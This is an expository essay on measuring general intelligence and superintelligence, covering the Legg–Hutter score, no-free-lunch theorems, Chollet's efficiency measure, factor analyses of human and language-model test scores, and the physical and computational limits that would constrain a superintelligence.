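| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.063 | 0.106 |

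Agent A scores almost twice as high as agent B on machine 1, but B scores almost three times as high as A on machine 2, even though each agent behaves the same way in both cases.

Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect has almost no limit unless the choice of machine is restricted. On some machines, AIXI scores close to zero while other agents score close to one. Any computable agent, including one that does nothing, scores almost as high as possible on at least one machine. They concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

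To prove the result about AIXI, they take whatever action AIXI would choose first and define an environment where that action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. They then choose a weighting that gives this environment, for example, 99.9% of the total weight. AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

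AIXI can't always correct a bad starting point by learning. Leike and Hutter describe a version that initially assigns a very high probability to getting zero reward forever if it departs from a certain routine. As long as the routine yields a little reward, this agent never departs from it, so it never learns that the danger is imaginary. In prediction, by contrast, a bad choice of machine adds only a limited number of errors.

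Leike and Hutter accept that such contrived machines are "unnatural", and a defender of the score can argue that nobody would choose them, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal was to rank machines by how easily they can simulate each other, but this method gave no stable ranking. Another would allow only machines that translate easily to and from a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may matter in practice.

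Comparing agents by dominance requires no weights, but it cannot rank them across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter show that for any agent, someone could construct an environment that rewards its choices and punishes a rival's, so no agent dominates another across all of them. Dominance can rank agents only on a more limited set of tasks, such as those people do.

These results refute the idea that mathematics alone supplies the one correct weighting, though some weightings can still be more sensible than others. We can reject one that ranks an agent that does nothing above a competent engineer, but to do so we rely on our own knowledge and values, which the formula was supposed to replace.

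### No-free-lunch theorems

Some critics go further and argue that general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 and which Goldfeder and colleagues also cite. According to the theorems, any two optimisation algorithms (methods that search for the best solution to a problem) perform equally well when their results are averaged over every possible problem, with each problem counting equally.

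A small prediction problem shows why. Suppose an agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to predict the third. An agent that always repeats the second digit is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and wrong for the other four possible strings. An agent that always predicts the opposite of the second digit is right for only those other four. If all eight strings are equally likely, both agents are right half the time, and no method could do better.

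The critics infer that no agent can be generally more intelligent than another. Legg and Hutter attribute a version of this argument to Bruce Edmonds, and reply that the theorems assume a uniform distribution over problems, which their score doesn't use. If 000 and 111 in the example each had a probability of 1/4, and the other six strings 1/12 each, the agent that repeats the last digit would be right two thirds of the time and its opposite one third.

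In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet similarly observes that our universe has particular laws of physics, so the problems that arise in it are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. This reply seems decisive, because if the theorems ruled out machines that are generally smarter than people, they would also rule out people who are generally smarter than a random guesser.

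The theorems do support the weaker conclusion that any ranking of agents depends on giving some problems more weight than others, since no agent is better than another when all problems count equally. The dispute is then again about which weights to use.

Like Goldfeder and colleagues, Chollet thinks that human intelligence is specialised. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, which resembles everyday navigation. When experimenters asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

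### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

In proposing his own measure, Chollet argues that performance on a task is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can raise it without making the system more intelligent, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. For example, OpenAI's program Five beat top human players of the video game Dota 2 after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, ordinary players found strategies that reliably defeated it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

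François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. A system is more intelligent if it needs less built-in knowledge and experience to reach a given level of skill across a broad range of tasks that differ substantially from those it has seen before. By this definition, the intelligence behind a finished chess program's skill is that of the engineers who designed it.

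This definition can reverse a ranking based on performance. Suppose one system wins 90% of its games after a million practice games, and another wins 80% after a thousand. The first performs better, but the second is probably more intelligent by Chollet's standard if both began with the same knowledge. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's puzzle benchmarks, found real systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by more than a factor of 1,000.

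Legg and Hutter had already rejected including resource limits in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They would also count an agent as intelligent if it used an impossibly large table of precomputed answers, provided that it succeeded in enough environments. The two approaches differ most over built-in knowledge and computation, but the Legg–Hutter score also rewards agents that learn quickly from experience.

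Any measure of efficiency also requires a decision about which inputs to count. AIXI makes excellent use of data but would need unlimited computation, so it would rank at the top on performance per unit of data and at the bottom on performance per unit of computation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a recent benchmark in Chollet's tradition that counts only the actions a system takes to solve an unfamiliar game-like environment and compares this with the number people need, a choice the paper calls "opinionated".

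*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, objects that such benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word.

The choice of definition also affects what counts as superintelligence. A machine could far outperform people in every field because it had trained on more data than anyone could read in a lifetime. Bostrom's definition would count it as superintelligent because he judges by performance. By Chollet's standard, it might be less intelligent than a child who learns each new game in a few minutes. The child's advantage would matter most in situations that nobody had prepared the machine for.

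### Why a ranking does not fix distances

A universal measure would also have to fix the distances between minds. An agreed ranking doesn't do this, as the scores for the mouse and Einstein showed. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) considers this problem much less widely recognised than the lack of an agreed definition. He gives the real example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. But every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by about ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds.

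The choice of scale matters even more when one scale has a ceiling and the other doesn't. Suppose three systems complete 90%, 99% and 99.9% of their tasks correctly. Measured by the percentage of tasks completed correctly, the second system is nine points better than the first, but the third is only marginally better than the second, by 0.9 points, and no later system can beat the third by more than 0.1 points. Measured by the average number of tasks per failure, the systems score 10, 100 and 1,000, so each is ten times better than the last.

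Ord discusses a similar pair of measures, reliability and the mean time between failures. As a system's reliability approaches 100%, its mean time between failures goes to infinity. He warns that the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, behaves somewhat like the mean time between failures. The time horizon is an estimate of the longest task an AI system can complete with a given probability of success, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it might still lack abilities that METR doesn't test.

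In a particular case, we can choose a scale based on how we will use the system. On a quiz of 100 separate questions, the third system would average less than one more correct answer than the second. But if a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, the first system would finish the job about 0.5% of the time, the second 61% and the third 95%, assuming mistakes are independent.

The Legg–Hutter score still requires this choice. Some of its computable environments reward each correct step, and others reward only a finished job. The size of the more reliable system's lead depends on how much weight each kind of environment gets, and therefore on the reference machine.

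## Evidence on how abilities go together in people and AI systems

As the example with 100 domains showed, a machine is far more likely to beat people at everything if its abilities rise and fall together. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how strongly abilities go together in people, and researchers now apply the same methods to language models.

### The general factor in human test scores

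In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Spearman proposed that a single quantity, the general factor or *g*, accounts for the positive correlations between tests.

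Factor analysis looks for a quantity that nobody measured directly but that would explain the correlations. In its simplest form, each test score is the person's *g* multiplied by a number called the test's *loading*, plus a part specific to that test. The specific parts are unrelated to each other, so the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose that four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Their correlations are then:

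| | Puzzles (0.7) | Arithmetic (0.6) | Memory (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Puzzles (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic (0.6) | | | 0.30 |

A researcher has to work out the loadings from the correlations alone. For vocabulary, we can multiply its correlations with puzzles and arithmetic, then divide by the correlation between those two tests. This gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, the square of vocabulary's loading, 0.8. Pairing puzzles with memory, or arithmetic with memory, also gives 0.64. If the three answers differed by more than chance could explain, one factor would not be enough to explain the scores.

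The squared loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread of its scores) that the factor explains. In this example the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, averaging about 44%. Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much variance as possible. It gives a higher figure, about 57% here, because it also absorbs some of the variation specific to each test. In real human data the first component typically captures 40 to 60% of the variance, according to a short review in Krakauer (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. So *g* explains much of the variation in scores, but people with the same *g* still differ considerably on individual tests.

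### A real capacity or a summary

Psychologists agree that the correlations exist but disagree about what causes them. Arthur Jensen thought *g* reflected something physical, such as the brain's processing speed or efficiency. Krakauer lists the main evidence for taking *g* seriously. Test batteries that different researchers designed separately produce general factors that correlate above 0.95 with each other, and *g* predicts education, job performance and health. Researchers have also found a general factor in mice.

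Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite two well-known critics, Stephen Jay Gould and Howard Gardner. Gould argued that psychologists had mistaken a mathematical summary for a thing in the head. The same correlations can fit a description with several overlapping factors, and the mathematics doesn't determine which description is true. Gardner held that people are predisposed to perform various specific intellectual operations, and he rejected the idea that the mind is an all-purpose processor.

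Other theories explain how a general factor could arise without any general ability. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes. Suppose there are 100 unrelated processes and each test uses 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, although no single process affects every test. According to a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities strengthen one another during childhood. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

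These theories account for the same test scores as Jensen's but predict different results from an intervention. If *g* is a single capacity, improving it would improve performance on every test, but if it is only an average over many processes, we may only be able to improve the individual processes. This difference matters more for AI than for people because developers can change a machine's abilities directly.

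A correlation among people may not hold for other kinds of minds. Someone who can multiply ten-digit numbers mentally is probably good at mathematics in general, but a pocket calculator can do the same multiplication without being good at mathematics in general. Factor analysis also can't detect abilities that everyone shares. Nearly all healthy adults can remember what they were doing an hour ago, so this ability explains almost none of the differences between them and wouldn't show up in *g*. A machine could score very well on every test used to measure *g* and still lack this ability completely.

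### One number for each language model

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above that level should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 12%.

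Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. They acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, but they assumed it could to see how well the formula would fit. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models.

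The index's units are still arbitrary. The formula fits equally well if we add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or stretch the whole scale, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The problem of weights also remains. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect count it twice. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

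Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the index's data to see what the single number leaves out. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working through long computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this as a description of Anthropic's Claude models, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. The remaining components looked like noise.

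### Other factor studies of language models

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found a single strong factor in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). They described it as "achievement" rather than artificial general intelligence because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than the ability to solve new kinds of problem.

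More recent work has mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one across 10 benchmarks in a sample of 156 models. Krakauer found one among 19 major releases, using tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance the main factor explains |
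|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 or later | About 50% |

In the largest study, *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues analyzed the results of more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures, including one with only a general factor and one with six unrelated factors. They preferred a structure in which each answer depends on a general factor and a smaller factor specific to its benchmark. However, many of these models are modified copies of a few originals, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,000 independent models.

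A single score is better for separating strong models from weak ones than for ranking the strongest. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of their leaderboard average, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did.

### What else could produce the factor

Most of these figures are higher than those for people. We have to consider how the models and tests were chosen before concluding that machines have a more unified intelligence than we do.

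Release dates are one likely cause of the correlation between AI systems' scores on different tests. Suppose a company has separate coding and medicine teams that share nothing, and each team raises its score by ten points a year. Across five yearly releases, the two scores will correlate perfectly. Human samples have no equivalent, because they don't include successive, improved versions of the same person. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of models, but it cautions that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to agree more, since almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one.

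Krakauer tested this explanation by analysing how far each model scored above or below what its release date predicted on each benchmark. The factor's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Release dates therefore contribute to the factor but don't explain most of it, at least in this small sample.

Model size is another candidate. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in such studies appears to be a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training. Kearns treats this as a measurement flaw, because researchers meant to measure ability but measured a design choice instead. Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor rose steeply and consistently with model size.

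But size may itself be a cause of general ability, in which case abilities really do rise together when developers build bigger models. Even then, they might not rise together when developers improve a model in some other way. Hardy and colleagues found that one common form of instruction tuning, which trains models to respond to requests, was associated with much better results on the factor specific to following instructions. It was also associated with worse results on the factor for a test of informal reasoning, although this second association was much less stable.

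Shared training data is harder to rule out as an explanation. Language models learn from overlapping internet text, and their developers know which benchmarks customers watch. None of these studies compares models trained on entirely different data, so they can't show whether the models' abilities go together because of a common mechanism or because of similar training.

The factor depends on the choice of tests. Ilić and Gignac thought that the similarity of their benchmarks had probably inflated their 66%, and they wanted to see spatial as well as verbal tests before speaking of general intelligence. But Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. The factor is therefore not just the result of giving models the same test several times, though all of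 these tests were ones that people chose to give to language models.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want versatile models. Epoch treats Claude's distinctive profile as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, but they might spend this money even if skills transferred well.

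### Why a strong factor is compatible with large gaps

Suppose three successive models score 20, 50 and 80 on a knowledge test and 5, 10 and 15 on a visual memory test, while a typical person scores 60 on both. The models' two scores correlate perfectly, so a single factor explains all the variance. Yet the newest model scores 20 points above the person on knowledge and 45 points below on visual memory. Standard factor analysis leaves out the average score on each test, so it can't show whether machines are ahead of people or behind.

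Correlated abilities could still make dominance much more likely. Suppose a machine had a 90% chance of beating people in each of 100 domains. If those chances were independent, its chance of winning in all 100 would be about 1 in 38,000. If its margins over people instead followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, the median Epoch AI found between benchmarks, that chance would be about one in two. But the studies measure how models differ from each other, not how their margins over people vary together, so we don't know what correlation to use.

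To compare machines with people, we need to give both the same tests. Most people solve abstract picture puzzles easily but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many language models have shown the opposite pattern. A single score can't rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

Some researchers therefore measure a capability profile. *A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, proposes that an AGI should match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its tests are based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which places general ability at the top of a hierarchy and broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it. The models tested had very uneven profiles. They did well where knowledge helped but had almost no ability to store new long-term memories.

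Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use to examine specific mental functions, and gave them to ten models from 2025. They found a general factor across 10 benchmarks, but also large gaps on these simple tests. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. The models received a full record of their earlier moves, so they didn't have to remember anything. Eleven people given the same record scored about 0.98 out of 1.

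Several models scored close to zero on the harder version when they saw the boxes only as pictures. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the best, scored a perfect 1.00 on the easy picture version but averaged 0.79 on the hard one, with large differences between runs. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with a text description that added no information about the game.

The gap was mostly on picture questions. In a text version of a pattern-completion test, GPT-5 got 54 to 61% of the answers right, depending on the format, while a group of nine people got about 44%. People did much better on the picture version, averaging 81%. The human samples were tiny, and newer models may already do better with pictures. Still, the results show that a model can score above or below people on what is meant to be the same ability, depending on how the question is presented.

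### Weaknesses inside a single skill

Ability can be uneven even within one board game. After AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, freely available programs became even stronger. In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained a new program solely to find the weaknesses of one of the best of these programs. The new program won nearly all of their games, although ordinary amateurs could beat it.

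The weaker Go program's most successful strategy was to let the stronger program surround a small group of stones, then encircle the surrounding stones. The stronger program did not respond to the danger until it was too late. A skilled amateur learned the method and beat top programs almost every time, without a computer's help during the game.

Developers then added such positions to the Go program's training, which gave it some protection against the original attack but did not make it reliable against new ones. By 2024 researchers had tested several defences, including a different type of neural network, and newly trained attackers could still beat all of them.

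The programs' high ratings were still accurate for normal play, because human professionals don't usually play this way and ordinary games therefore include very few of the positions in which the programs are weak. The programs are superhuman at Go if a capability profile treats "playing Go" as one entry, but if we list this kind of encirclement separately, they fall below a competent amateur on that entry and no longer dominate people even at Go.

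### Whether the gaps close

AI systems often overcome known weaknesses quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that the leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. Tests that were expected to stay difficult for years now do so for only months. This is evidence against the view that each weakness is permanent.

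The closing of known gaps is weaker evidence that the total number of gaps is shrinking. Once a benchmark exposes a weakness, developers have a reason to train for it, while untested weaknesses get no such attention. New benchmarks also tend to attract interest when the best models do badly on them. We would therefore see gaps steadily appear and close whether or not the total was falling.

Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialised. Across four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released after September 2024. But the later group contained only four models, far too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges. The factor also tends to be weaker among models with similar overall ability, even if their design has not changed.

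Krakauer also found that after removing the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between his five benchmarks were negative. The calculation nearly guarantees this, so it is weak evidence of trade-offs between skills. All five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the factor, so the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that scores above expectation on one test must score below it on others. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer reports −0.24. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding, which suggests smaller clusters of related skills.

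On present evidence, developers can close most gaps they know about, but broad improvement doesn't reliably remove the ones they haven't looked for. This makes superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which allows a few weaknesses, considerably more plausible than strict dominance across all abilities.

Better data could settle more of the question. Researchers could choose a long list of tasks in advance, keep the questions secret, and give them to people and to each new generation of models. The list should include unusual tasks that no developer has a commercial reason to train for. Epoch AI proposes a test of this kind but cautions that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. If people led on steadily fewer tasks, including fewer of the unusual ones, the models' abilities would be rising together.

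A fixed list would still miss weaknesses like those of the Go programs, so researchers would also need to search for failures with the same effort each time and record how long it took to find one. To test whether abilities go together for deep or contingent reasons, they could train copies of the same model on different single skills and measure how much each copy improved at everything else.

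## Limits set by physics, mathematics and missing information

Developers may go on closing the gaps between machines and people, but machines can't improve without end. Ord lists six ceilings at which improvement might stop:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts, and could lose a game that began with the odds against it.
- A given amount of matter and energy may support only so much intelligence. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, so if a mind needed many stars to go further, it would have to wait a very long time.
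- The type of hardware may impose a lower limit. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The type of algorithm may do the same. The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other program that uses the same amount of computation.
- Training data leave out much of what people know, especially skills and circumstances that are hard to put into words.
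- Progress may stall below all of these levels because of some weakness in the AI system that began the process.

Ord warns that people often assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the first of these ceilings, and then reason as if the resulting machine would know everything. An explosion that stopped at a lower ceiling could produce a much weaker machine, and explosions starting from different systems might end at different levels.

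Genewein and colleagues list the limits that would apply to any superintelligence: physics, the pace of events in the real world, the difficulty of rearranging matter, ignorance, hard computational problems and logic. They caution that we can rarely tell from these limits whether a particular feat, such as simulating a full human brain, is possible.

### Energy, speed and space

No signal travels faster than light, so communication between the parts of a large computer takes time. But light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, while the fastest nerve signals cover about 10 centimetres, so a computer 300 kilometres wide could have internal delays no longer than a brain's. Bremermann's limit caps how fast matter can process information, at about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. The Bekenstein bound caps how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold, at roughly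 10^42 bits for an object with the mass and volume of a brain. Both limits are far above what any brain or chip achieves.

Landauer's principle comes closer to a practical limit. Whenever a computer erases one bit of information, it must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a note from a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop, converts this minimum into a limit on FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on a computer. We can then compare the limit with the brain:

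1. One joule of energy is enough to erase about 3 × 10^20 bits at most.
2. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps.
3. A computer could therefore perform about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Today's chips manage about 10^13, so they could improve by a factor of about three million.
4. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. At the limit, that much power would allow 6 × 10^20 FLOP per second.
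5. The researcher Joe Carlsmith roughly estimated that 10^15 FLOP per second would probably be enough to match the brain, given the right software. The limit is about 600,000 times higher.

The second and fifth steps are the weakest. Ordinary circuits erase many intermediate results, and moving data around also takes energy. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the margin over the brain would fall from 600,000 to 6,000. Nobody has measured the brain's work in FLOP, and if the true figure is 100 times Carlsmith's, the margin would fall further, to 60. But Landauer's principle covers only operations that erase information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in theory exceed the limit.

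Engineers may never get near the physical limits on computation. Forethought cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the current type of chip can become only about 200 times more efficient, which would be an example of Ord's hardware ceiling. At that efficiency, 20 watts would still power 40 times as much computation as Carlsmith's figure for the brain. A machine can also use far more than 20 watts. With a gigawatt, today's chips could perform 10^22 FLOP per second, ten million times Carlsmith's figure, if someone could supply enough chips and electricity. The physical limits therefore allow far more computation than the human brain performs.

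### How much room Forethought found

Forethought also estimated how far effective compute could grow in total, setting aside human constraints such as regulation. The estimates are in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 12 |
| Better chip technology | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, with energy collected on Earth | 5 | 23 |
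| More chips, with all the energy the sun emits | 9 more | 32 |

The software figure starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP, or about 32 years of brain activity at Carlsmith's rate. In March 2025 Forethought projected that a future model, GPT-6, would need 10^29 FLOP to train. If each operation were equally useful in both cases, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which leaves room for five orders of magnitude of improvement. Forethought adds four to ten more because people spend little of their lives in focused study and the brain came from a blind evolutionary search under biological constraints. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

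The first part of this estimate compares a model that starts from nothing with a baby whose brain has already been shaped by evolution. If we counted evolution as part of human training, people would look much less efficient. The second part is a judgement about learners that don't exist, and its range alone makes the total uncertain by a factor of a million.

The energy figure is based on the assumptions that AI chips could go from using 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity to using 10–30%, a hundredfold increase, and that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy people capture by 3,000. Together these would increase the energy available to AI chips by a factor of 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. This limit is set by the available sunlight, and people might refuse to cover so much of the planet with solar panels.

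Adding the rows also assumes that the improvements don't interfere with each other, but the most efficient software might run badly on the most efficient hardware. Forethought calls the note rough and is less confident in its methods and conclusions. Even if the Earth-based total were ten orders of magnitude too high, effective compute could still grow by a factor of ten trillion.

### Problems that no program can solve

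Some limits would remain even with unlimited energy. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program, H, existed, we could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then stops if H predicts that D will run for ever and runs for ever if H predicts that D will stop. H would be wrong about D either way, so H can't exist. Kurt Gödel had proved a related limit on mathematics. Any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unproved.

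These results limit people as well, if a computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does. Genewein and colleagues describe the underlying assumption, that a computer can simulate any physical process, as widely accepted but disputed. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can reproduce. If he is right, people might have insights that no amount of computation would give a machine. If he is wrong, Turing's and Gödel's results give us no reason to expect that machines can't surpass people. A program can also often work out whether another program will stop, even though no program can do this in every case.

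### Hard problems and good-enough answers

A program could solve other problems in principle, but only after an impossibly long time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A program can easily check any one group of 300, but a network of three billion people contains more than 10^2,000 groups of that size, and nobody knows a significantly faster method than checking them all.

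The P versus NP question is whether we can quickly solve every problem whose answers we can quickly check. "Quickly" here means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but the question was still open in December 2026.

Critics who cite such limits therefore often rely on unproved assumptions. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow admitted that some of these assumptions might be false but thought nobody was likely to disprove them soon. One of his examples was a strong form of the exponential time hypothesis. The ordinary form concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some setting of *n* on/off switches satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three switches. According to this form, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where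 *c* is some fixed positive number.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof, found by an AI model, that even the ordinary form of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. Fortnow had not verified the proof when he wrote *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) for the blog Computational Complexity, but he thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

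The new method saves very little on problems of realistic size. Its exponent grows as *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*) instead of *n*. If we ignore constant factors and use base-2 logarithms, a problem with a million switches would take about 2^970,000 steps instead of 2^1,000,000. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the standard method engineers already use. Ryan Williams of MIT, who is helping to organise a review of the proofs, is more hopeful. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, he said it was "still a theoretical result" but thought it opened up the possibility of much more efficient computing.

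A month after the refutation, AI also helped to establish a limit. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof from Anthropic about the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The similar quantity *ad* − *bc*, the determinant, is easy to compute even for large tables. The proof shows that any general formula for the permanent built from additions and multiplications, even one that reuses intermediate results, needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. No superintelligence could find a formula of this kind that avoids that growth, but the result leaves P versus NP open.

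A proved limit usually concerns the worst case, but we may only need a good answer to a typical case. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates the difference with the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of places. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, a possible saving of less than 0.01%. They finished proving that his route was the shortest in May 2004, after using the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

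Cryptography is an important exception because its designers look for problems that are hard in typical cases as well as the worst ones, and a nearly correct key is useless. Even a superintelligence might be unable to break a good cipher without stealing the key. Fortnow thinks that, outside code-breaking, we are running out of practical problems that we could solve only if P equaled NP.

### Search that grows exponentially

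A chess player has about 35 possible moves each turn, on average. A program that looks *d* moves ahead by brute force therefore has to examine about 35^*d* sequences. With a million times more computation, it could look only about 3.9 moves further ahead (log(1,000,000) / log(35)). Forethought's 23 orders of magnitude would add about 15 moves.

A better search method gains much more from the same increase in computation. If a program could safely ignore all but three moves each turn, a millionfold increase would let it look almost 13 moves further ahead. Genewein and colleagues write that brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, with any amount of computation. In their view, breakthroughs come from more efficient search, such as by learning to estimate how good a position is without playing it out.

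The number of possible chess games grows exponentially with the number of moves, so neither people nor programs can search the whole game and play perfectly. The best programs still beat every human player, because even the human champion's play is well short of perfect.

### Prediction in chaotic systems

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measurements 1,000 times more precise keep a forecast useful for about 20 more days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measurements a million times more precise would add about 40 days.

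The gain is smaller still if tiny errors grow faster than large ones, which may be true of the atmosphere. Suppose the last doubling of the error before a forecast becomes useless takes two days, the one before it one day, the one before that half a day, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + …, which never exceeds four days. No forecast could then be useful more than four days ahead, however precise the measurements and however intelligent the forecaster.

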